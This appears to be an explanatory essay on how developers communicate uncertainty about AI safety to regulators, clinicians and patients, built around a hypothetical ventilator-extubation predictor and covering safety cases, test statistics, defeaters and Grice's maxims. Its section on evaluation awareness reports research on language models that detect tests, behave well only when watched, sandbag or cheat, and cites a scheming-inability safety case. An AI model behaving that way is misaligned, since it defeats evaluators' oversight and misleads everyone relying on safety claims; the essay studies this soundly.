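# Communicating uncertainty about the safety of AI systems to people with different knowledge

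## Who tells whom what about an AI system's safety

A safety claim states that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Manufacturers have long made such claims about lifts, aircraft and reactors, and they now make them about AI systems. The people who make a claim usually know the system much better than the people who act on it, but neither group can be certain that the claim is true. Communicating uncertainty about AI safety means telling regulators, users and the people the system affects how well supported the claim is and where it might fail.

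The word "acceptably" is needed because complex systems are almost never free of all danger. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) points out that definitions of safety therefore tend to be based on risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Someone then has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and for whom.

### Learned behaviour

Programmers write conventional software as instructions. When lives depend on the software, engineers set out the safety requirements first, refine them at each stage of design and coding, and check the finished product against them. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with machine learning, where developers train a model on data, measure how well it performs, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results.

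A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine the model's output for a given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong, over a long series of corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the result as a model that has learned its task from examples and whose inner workings researchers still understand poorly. A developer can read every weight and still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next input.

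Developers assess a model's safety by testing it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. This works up to a point, but the tests cover only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. McDermid and colleagues mention image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, a fault that a tester would be unlikely to find using ordinary pictures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release are an unreliable guide to usefulness or risk afterwards. Kaas and Habli argue that a claim of AI safety can therefore be at best fallible knowledge, a well-justified belief whose justification does not rule out error.

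### A hospital system and its four parties

Kaas and Habli take their running example from intensive care. They imagine a hospital with an AI system that predicts whether a patient on a ventilator is ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube from the windpipe. The timing is hard to judge. Removing the tube too early can force doctors to reinsert it in an emergency, while removing it too late raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia, according to *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023). *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review of breathing support, reports that between 20% and 50% of patients die when extubation fails.

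The deployment is imaginary, but the technology exists. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predict readiness within the next hour. The researchers trained them on records of 1,839 hospital admissions, tuned them on another 229 and tested them on 231 more. Both networks were right about 87% of the time. On a common scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.93 to 0.94. Other groups have built similar tools, including one trained on data from 3,602 patients that scored 0.85 on the same scale, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Mechanical Ventilation Weaning Success*, a 2024 review.

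Four parties have to make up their minds about such a system, and they face different decisions.

The developer must decide whether the system is good enough to offer to hospitals, and on what conditions. That includes choosing which errors to tolerate. A wrong "ready" may send a patient back onto the ventilator in an emergency, and a wrong "not ready" keeps a patient on it longer than necessary. The developer can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

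The regulator must decide whether hospitals may use the system, and accuracy alone is a weak basis for that decision. The two research networks differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet one gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender and age, while the other gave noticeable weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since a model that makes no direct use of such characteristics can still treat groups differently. Still, seeing the difference in weights tells a regulator what to ask about.

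The clinician decides at the bedside whether to act on a prediction about one patient. They may have information that the system lacks, and they may be morally, and perhaps legally, responsible for the outcome.

The patient must decide whether to accept the plan or object to it. Someone on a ventilator often can't, so a relative or other proxy decides. McDermid and colleagues use the term "prediction-recipients" for people in this position, who never operate the system but bear the consequences of its errors.

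In the conversations that Kaas and Habli sketch, the developer answers questions from the clinician and the regulator, and the clinician answers the patient's. The developer and the patient never talk, so the patient hears about the system's safety only from someone who did not build or test it. If the developer has a reservation and doesn't tell the clinician, the patient has no other way to learn of it. Kaas and Habli propose using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative talk to test how well such exchanges go.

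### The documents that carry safety claims

Much of what the parties know comes from paper, and four kinds of document do most of the work.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. The company that makes or runs the system writes it, traditionally for regulators and independent assessors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, from which it spread to fields including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case for the extubation system might start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe for intensive care at one named hospital. It would then divide this into smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: the predictions are accurate enough for that hospital's patients, the staff have been trained, and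 the alerts do not overwhelm them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases lack much of what older industries include. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and revise it until the system goes out of service, whereas the AI versions mostly argue from tests on a finished model. They observe that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument.

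A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests, limits and risks, usually issued when the model is released. Its readers include business customers, academic researchers and journalists. Unlike a safety case, a system card need not argue for a conclusion and can leave readers to interpret the results themselves.

Risk reports are newer and contain more argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing reports covering what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what protections are in place, how large the overall risk is, and whether the benefits justify it. The company redacts sensitive details and aims to have outside experts review the reports. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026. The August edition ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it for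 revealing much that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The natural audience is readers like him, who have the time and background to get through a report of that length.

The manufacturer writes the instructions for use, which are for the people who operate the product. Of the four documents, this may well be the only one a busy clinician reads. It covers the product's purpose, the conditions under which it works and its known limits. For the extubation system, it might name the kinds of patient in its training records and the training that staff need.

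The developer or manufacturer normally writes all four, and it has an interest in what the reader concludes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, insurers, investors and policymakers among those who depend on AI companies' claims and cannot check them, partly because the relevant details are confidential and partly because interpreting them takes expertise. It proposes independent audits, with a full report for the company's board and executives, and sometimes for regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

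### Kinds of uncertainty

"We are not sure that it is safe" can mean several things, and two distinctions help to separate them. Both come from general work on risk and statistics. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) sets them out for people who have to explain uncertainty to others.

Uncertainty can come from chance (aleatory) or from missing knowledge (epistemic). Before a coin is tossed, uncertainty about the result is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the result is fixed but nobody has seen it. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, but after the toss a person can remove the uncertainty by lifting the hand.

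Some of the uncertainty about whether a patient can manage without a breathing tube comes from chance. *Bridging the Gap* reports that extubation fails in 10% to 20% of patients who meet every criterion for readiness and pass a trial of breathing on their own, and *Reintubation in the ICU*, a 2026 study, gives the same range for critically ill adults. If the system gives a group of similar patients an 85% chance of success, and that figure is exactly right, about fifteen in a hundred will still need the tube back, and nobody can say in advance which fifteen. Uncertainty can also come from missing knowledge. Kaas and Habli imagine a system trained on patients in London and then used in Tokyo. Its error rate in Tokyo is unknown on the first day, but the hospital could find it out by running the system alongside its doctors for a few months and comparing the results.

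The boundary is less firm than it seems in the coin example. *Bridging the Gap* lists a weak cough among the risk factors for failed extubation. If the system doesn't measure coughing, failures from that cause look like bad luck, but if someone adds the measure, some of them become predictable. Several of the critics surveyed in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) make similar points, such as that what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and calls the division too simple for machine learning. For someone who has to explain a risk to a patient or a regulator, the division still settles whether it would be worth waiting for more evidence.

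The other distinction is between direct uncertainty, which is about a fact or number itself, and indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of a criminal trial, where the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence are indirect.

The extubation system's accuracy of 87% comes from 231 admissions. If each admission counts as one independent trial, simple sampling arithmetic gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. This is direct uncertainty, which is quicker to explain than the indirect kind. The researchers measured accuracy on stored records, so the figure cannot show how tired clinicians would respond to the predictions on a real ward, or whether patients elsewhere resemble those in the records. More records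 from the same source would shrink the margin of error but would not resolve these doubts. A developer who reports only a narrow margin may be truthful about it but leaves out what may be the larger problem.

### One prediction and the whole system

AI systems often report uncertainty about their outputs, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about their safety. *Explainable Machine Learning to Predict Successful Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* describes a model that gave one patient a 0.27 probability of successful extubation and another 0.73. Each number applies to a single patient, whereas a safety claim covers how the system behaves across all the patients it will be used on, including how often it errs and in which direction.

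A model's stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is correct. In the example from CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, outputs with a reported confidence of 80% are correct 80% of the time. Someone has to test the system to establish whether it is calibrated, because a clinician who sees "0.73" on a screen cannot tell from the number whether to believe it.

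A model's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail on unfamiliar cases, where help would be most useful. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on a standard set of small photographs, then tested them on pictures of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. A common method uses disagreement among such networks to measure epistemic uncertainty, so the house numbers should have produced more disagreement than the familiar pictures, but they did not do so systematically. Networks with similar training can all be confidently wrong about the same input.

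A small medical study also shows that the uncertainty given with an individual prediction leaves out performance figures a regulator would want. Igarashi (2023), an abstract for the *42nd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, describes a network that predicts failed extubation and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The network was more accurate than a version without the uncertainty output, but its accuracy on data from a second hospital was 51%. It caught 73% of the failures there, and only 17% of its warnings were correct. Of that hospital's 88 patients, 77 came off the ventilator successfully, so a rule that always predicted success would have been right 88% of the time but missed every failure.

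### A wider audience

Safety cases developed as a way for developers, regulators and assessors to communicate with one another, and these groups share much of their training and vocabulary. Kaas and Habli note that designing AI systems, and assessing whether they are safe and ethically acceptable, is becoming more "participatory", meaning that people whom a system will affect help to shape and judge it before it is finished. In the hospital, these people could include former intensive-care patients, their families and the nurses who watch the ventilators. Some projects have already tried such arrangements.

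Anyone with a say in whether a system is acceptable needs to understand the claim that it is safe and the doubts about that claim. Most of the newcomers have never read a safety case. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns researchers in its teaching material that stakeholders may not know how scientists handle uncertainty, and that communication and trust can break down as a result. Even the expert audience includes more than the traditional three parties. McDermid and colleagues count accident investigators, courts and insurers among those who may demand an explanation, and each would ask the developer of the extubation system different questions.

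## Why knowledge of an AI system's safety is fallible

Kaas and Habli base their view that knowledge of AI safety is at best fallible on four premises. First, a safety claim describes a state of affairs. Second, if a safety case supports the claim, it is a claim to knowledge and not just an opinion. Third, that support consists of informal argument, which does not make its conclusion certain. Fourth, AI systems have features that would rule out certainty even if engineers could argue more rigorously. Each premise invites objections, and the answers affect what a developer should tell a regulator or a patient.

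### Facts, thresholds and values

Kaas and Habli treat the claim that the extubation system is acceptably safe for one named hospital as a claim about facts, such as the percentage of test patients whom the system wrongly predicted to be ready. It is not a recommendation that the hospital use the system. One might object that "safe" nearly always carries advice, since someone who says that lifts are safe is usually telling a nervous listener to get in. Kaas and Habli reply by separating two statements about a lift. "The cables can bear a hundred times any load" is an engineering claim. "A lift should not count as safe unless its cables can bear a thousand times any load" is a value judgment, of the kind people make when they set safety requirements. A developer who later calls the system "acceptably safe" is only reporting that it meets those requirements.

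This works best where someone other than the manufacturer sets the requirements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, standards that specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so developers had to work out for themselves how much assurance was enough. Even older industries do not always set a numerical threshold. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Somebody has to weigh effort against gain for each system, so people are still making value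 judgments while the engineers write the safety case.

Sometimes nobody has set a threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a definition, it is unclear what would make the claim false.

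Even after the threshold is fixed, there is still what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values.

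Suppose the regulator announces in advance that no more than 2% of the system's "ready" predictions may be wrong. The developer checks 300 of them and finds four errors, or 1.3%. This is below the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 3% would make four or fewer errors about one time in twenty. The developer must then decide whether to declare the limit met or collect another thousand cases first. That decision depends on how much weight one gives to patients whom a bad system would harm and how much to patients who would spend extra days on a ventilator waiting for a good one, and the 2% limit doesn't specify those weights.

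The regulator could also set the standard of proof in advance, for example by requiring 95% confidence. This is sensible, and it makes the value judgment earlier and more public, but some judgments will still be made later. Kaas and Habli concede in a footnote that values affect which evidence people gather and how they read it, so two people may disagree about whether the same results meet the same requirement. They claim only that facts and values can be separated in principle. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. The same 9,000 outputs from a model can therefore yield three different failure rates.

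*Inductive Risk* surveys Rudner's many critics. Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it, and Gregor Betz argued that scientists can hedge their claims enough to avoid any risky acceptance. Heather Douglas, by contrast, wants scientists to weigh the social consequences of error when they set the burden of proof, "as part of an ideal for scientific reasoning".

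Jeffrey's advice is appealing here, and the developer could follow it by reporting four errors in 300, with the margin of error, and leaving the verdict to the regulator. The developer would then be reporting evidence rather than making a safety claim. Anyone who calls a system "acceptably safe" has weighed the two kinds of mistake against each other, knowingly or not. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. The claim is factual once someone has fixed the threshold, the standard of proof and the meaning of failure, and a listener who hasn't been told these does not know which fact the developer is asserting.

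### Is "knowledge" the right word?

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by luck and so fall short of knowledge. A developer might misread two columns of a test report and, because the mistakes cancel out, correctly conclude that the system is safe. Kaas and Habli exclude such cases by also requiring the belief to come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Reading and understanding the results of safety tests can be such a process.

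Knowledge that the extubation system is safe is fallible in the sense that the developer would have the same test results and the same careful argument if the system were unsafe. In that case, the developer would have made a reasonable mistake and would never have known that the system was safe, because no one can know a falsehood.

The worry that talk of knowledge invites overconfidence has some force, because a patient who hears "we know it is safe" will not assume that the evidence leaves room for error. A theory that requires knowledge to come from a reliable process is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because whether a process is reliable is an empirical question. In aviation, people can compare decades of safety assessments with the accidents that followed, but frontier AI has no comparable record. The evaluation gap described earlier is also a reason to doubt that reading test results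 reliably leads to true beliefs about how a model will behave after release. Some AI safety claims may therefore not meet the theory's requirement for knowledge.

However, treating every claim short of certainty as mere opinion would hide from listeners the difference between a system with a decade of good evidence for its safety and one that nobody has tested. The word "knowledge" is useful for marking that difference, provided that developers have to justify using it with evidence.

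A developer can produce a safety case without doing the work needed to justify it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what everyone already wanted to conclude. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer reason for doubt. A good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Now teams are under pressure to release quickly, and AI tools can draft a coherent safety case that no one at the company properly understands.

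### Informal argument and formal proof

In a formal argument, such as a mathematical proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true and the steps contain no mistakes. Safety cases mostly work differently. Kaas and Habli describe them using the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who studied everyday and legal arguments. In Toulmin's scheme, a claim rests on data, a "warrant" justifies inferring the claim from the data, and "conditions of rebuttal" are the circumstances in which that inference fails.

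One developer of the extubation system can tell another that it is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94. A clinician would also need the warrant, which explains what the score measures and why a high score bears on patient safety. The conditions of rebuttal might be that the system has moved to another hospital or the staff have had no training. Either can invalidate the conclusion even if the data are still true. Kaas and Habli consider this an advantage because people should be able to challenge a safety claim.

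*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, goes part of the way towards formal proof. It asks for arguments that are mostly deductive, so that the top claim follows if the claims beneath it are true. This makes the argument clearer, because a critic no longer has to guess where the weak step is. The remaining doubt is mainly about the claims at the bottom, which still rest on observation.

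The same thing happens when engineers prove something about the system itself. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the example of a car with automated emergency braking. Suppose engineers can identify a set S of known safe states, covering such things as the positions and speeds of the car and everything around it. The task is then to prove

EB(S) ⊆ S

which means that if the braking system takes over while the car is in one of these states, the car will end up in one of them too. A successful proof allows no exceptions. But it holds only for S, and someone had to draw up S. Roads are an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely, so some dangerous situations will be missing from the engineers' model. The car also has to find out what state it is in, using sensors that can go wrong. Lens flare can distort a camera image, and a manhole cover can produce a false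 radar reflection. The theorem remains true in these cases, but the car is not in the situation that the theorem describes.

Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of the networks in general-purpose models, given long-standing doubts that these methods are practical even for much simpler software. Better proof techniques may reduce this problem, but engineers would still need a specification, and it is hard to imagine a formal definition of "harmful answer" that covered everything people might ask a chatbot. A proof is worth having where engineers can get one because it rules out whole classes of error, but the safety claim it supports could still be wrong.

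### What AI adds

So far the argument applies to lifts as much as to AI, because a lift's safety also rests on informal argument and on observations of steel that could be mistaken. To support the fourth premise, Kaas and Habli give several reasons why claims about AI are more exposed to error than claims about lifts.

One reason is unspecified behaviour, which results from learning by example. Nobody wrote down a complete rule for when a patient is ready for extubation, for instance. Rueß and Burton call the difference between the intended function and the specified one a "semantic gap". They attribute it partly to giving machines decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgment, which nobody knows how to specify.

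Developers also release general-purpose systems with no particular setting in mind. The same model might make follow-up calls to cataract patients, or a hospital might adapt it for a different task. A hospital can rule out particular risks by describing its own setting in detail, but Kaas and Habli argue that even a detailed description can't establish for certain that the system will behave safely there. The opacity of neural networks, described earlier, makes the problem worse for both clinicians and developers.

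Kaas and Habli think that the number of people an AI system can affect makes even fallible knowledge of its safety hard to obtain. A company can copy a medical model to thousands of hospitals, so a blind spot in the model can endanger far more patients than one doctor's blind spot would. Many products also build on the same few foundation models, which are large models that other firms adapt to their own purposes, so a flaw in one of these models can appear in every product built on it.

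They allow that people who assign a high enough likelihood or severity to a harm can trivially claim to know for certain that a system is unsafe, and they include people who worry about human extinction in this group. This is unfair, because that worry doesn't require certainty. A small probability of an enormous loss can justify precautions, and people who argue this way are reasoning under uncertainty like everyone else.

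All four features vary in degree. A predictor that reads a fixed set of measurements in one intensive-care unit encounters a far narrower range of situations than a chatbot open to the public. The statement "No AI system is certainly safe" is true of both, but it is of almost no use to a regulator. The regulator needs to know how much room for error is left, and part of that can be calculated.

### What a perfect test record can show

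Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the uses that the system will actually face, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of a record this good would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%, but the record does not support a lower figure at that level of confidence.

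Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the general rule, which they credit to Hanley: after n cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of a complication is about 3/n, as long as n is greater than 30. The 3 appears because e^−3 is roughly 0.05. At the time, surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, and the paper was meant to remind them that a complication can still be possible even if it hasn't happened yet.

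A limit of 0.1% may be good or bad depending on how much people use the system. In a hospital that performs 300 extubations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about one failure every three years. At a million uses a day, it would mean 1,000 failures a day. A perfect record in 3,000 tests is compatible with anything from zero to 1,000 daily failures at that level of use, and the true number may well be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

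The gap between testing and use is often wider than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as the test set gets larger, and extrapolate to more queries. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is more informative than reporting that a test found no bad answers, but a forecast of one in 1,000 could still mean a true risk of anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The method also relies on an assumption about how the rarest cases behave, and the forecasts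 are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

Randomness in a model's output is another reason to distrust a short record without failures. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small open model on the same prompts up to 100 times. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few repeats, rose with more, and stabilized only after a moderate number.

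When an AI agent fails every test of a dangerous multi-step task, how much this shows about its safety depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete such a task, for example setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. In an example with four milestones, the agent fails all ten attempts at each, and the testers want 97.5% confidence that it has no more than a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted bound. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten. If a report gives the forty failures but doesn't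 state whether the agent keeps its progress, readers can't tell which figure applies.

### When tests differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real uses involve something the 3,000 tests never covered, and that the system fails in half of those cases. At a million uses a day, this produces 5,000 failures, five times the maximum implied by the 0.1% limit. That limit was correct only for the kind of case in the tests. More tests of the same kind would lower it further, but the 5,000 failures would continue.

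Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the missing link between test results and deployment the "transport assumption". In their setting, this is the assumption that an agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. They state that the tests do not check this. It is also not enough for the assumption to hold on average. For example, an agent might succeed at every attempt on one day in a hundred, when conditions suit it, and fail at every attempt on all other days. Testers who start afresh each time will measure a success rate of 1% at each step. If they treat the steps as independent, they will conclude that the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a two-step task in two attempts. The true chance is 1 in 100, because conditions that suit the agent at one step also suit it at the other.

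The 0.1% limit expresses direct uncertainty, as defined earlier, while doubt about whether the tests resemble real use is indirect uncertainty. No formula converts one into the other, so someone who knows how the testers chose the cases and how people will use the system has to judge how much the tests differ from real use.

### Evaluation awareness

The extubation system cannot recognise a test. It receives measurements and returns a prediction, whether the measurements come from a stored record or a living patient. Large language models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This creates a difference between tests and real use that choosing test cases with ordinary care may not remove. The cues may be mundane, such as an oddly tidy scenario or an exam-style question.

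In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1 as the extubation networks. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts using the model's internal activity.

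Li and colleagues explain that a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because the situation looks like a test, which would make it seem safer than it is. It might also behave badly because the scenario looks like a simulation in which nobody can get hurt, which would make it seem less safe than it is. In tests of its capabilities, a model might deliberately underperform or cheat by exploiting the fact that the task is a test.

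A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises recent experiments. In one, the rate of covert actions changed when researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning or removed them. In another, with openly available reasoning models, the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers. Where researchers altered the models' awareness more directly, both the size and the direction of the effect varied from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. One outside evaluator has already declined to give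 an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

A developer cannot correct for differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use by subtracting a fixed amount from the test score, because nobody knows in advance whether the score is too high or too low. Running more tests does not help either if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Even three million tests without a failure would then provide very little evidence about its behaviour outside them. Reducing this uncertainty requires other kinds of evidence, such as records of real use or studies of the model's internal activity.

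### Defeaters and residual doubt

A developer who cannot offer certainty can still tell people where the doubts are. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason or finding that would undermine a safety claim or a step in the argument for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as nurses' reports that patients whom the extubation system classified as ready keep needing the tube back. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that clerks mislabelled some of the test records. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the accuracy figure may be correct for London but still be a poor reason to expect the same accuracy in Tokyo.

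*Assurance 2.0* makes the search for defeaters systematic and requires the finished case to record those that have been answered. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Kaas and Habli distinguish this from infallibility. A team can answer every objection anyone has raised and still be wrong because of one nobody has thought of.

Google DeepMind's safety case shows that a defeater can come from an unexpected source. The case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this assumption with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a single faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody had hidden anything,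 but the update still passed through ordinary controls into a very widely used system. The example removes one reason for thinking that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, though it does not show that the model was dangerous.

Some doubts, called residual doubts, remain because resolving them would take too long or cost too much, or because nobody knows how. Even small ones add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that an argument with only seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. In established industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, a named risk owner decides whether to accept these doubts, and the safety case records what the engineers did about them.

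In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineering teams document defeaters (doubts about a safety claim) inconsistently and often lose the reasoning behind them. They warn that unaddressed defeaters lead to unwarranted confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised the doubt and how, which part of the system it affects and under what conditions, how severe and how likely the problem is, what the team did about it, what risk remains, and what event should make the team look again. The card also preserves objections that the team rejected. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes.

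A card for the extubation system might record that the training data included no measure of coughing and that this probably hides some failures. It might also record that nurses will check coughing by hand in the meantime, and that the team will reopen the question if more than a certain number of patients in a month need the tube put back. A clinician could act on that, but not on a general warning that the system may make mistakes. The evidence for the cards is limited so far, because Gohar and colleagues tried them on two case studies and have not yet tested them with users.

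Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same idea to the people who decide whether to release a system. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they understand, including a register of what they do not. Each entry records how well they understand something and whether their decision depends on it. An executive can safely not know how a test works internally if only its result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption that the executive only half understands, the honest options are to learn more, to explain why it is reasonable to rely on someone who does understand it, or to postpone the decision. The statement also has a place to record unease that the decision-maker cannot yet explain, as a prompt to investigate further.

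In their proposal, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn about safety cases that look too good, a problem they call "pathological coherence". A team can make a case seem coherent by leaving out awkward facts, playing down dissent, or defining the system so narrowly that the problems fall outside it. A reader therefore has reason to be suspicious of a case for a complex system that contains no open doubts. It is not known how well the method works in practice. The researchers tried it on an invented robotics company and on a published argument about AI and human extinction. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet given them to anyone.

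Cards and registers can record only the doubts that someone has put into words. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, imagine a meeting before a test flight. The project managers know that the operating limits of one piece of equipment are missing from its documents, but nobody has followed this up since the design phase. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too many tasks at once, but is not sure that this matters and says nothing, so nobody else in the room knows about the doubt.

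Leong and colleagues compiled a checklist that can help with doubts like the engineer's. It lists possible causes of accidents from more than thirty areas of safety research, covering people, organisations, technology, processes, information and the environment. They warn against relying on it too heavily, since no list is complete. But the list includes distraction, so a team that went through it before the flight would have had to discuss distraction whether or not the engineer spoke up.

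## Grice's maxims as a test of safety communication

A team can record every doubt it has about the extubation system and still explain those doubts badly to a clinician or a patient. To tell good explanations from bad ones, Kaas and Habli use Paul Grice's account of ordinary talk in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Turner, in *POSSIBLE (How to read Grice)*, argues that Grice mainly wanted to make progress in philosophy, for example on whether the English word "and" means anything more than the logician's symbol for it, and used everyday conversations as illustrations. Others can still use his ideas to judge talk about safety, but some of his caveats matter more there than in small talk.

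### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

People in a conversation usually share a purpose, or at least a direction, and each expects the other's remarks to fit it. Grice turns this expectation into a rule, the Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the conversation requires at each stage, given its "accepted purpose or direction". He places four groups of maxims under this principle.

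- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. In particular, don't say what you believe to be false, and don't say anything "for which you lack adequate evidence".
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscure expressions, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Grice finds similar expectations wherever people do things together. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect to be handed salt.

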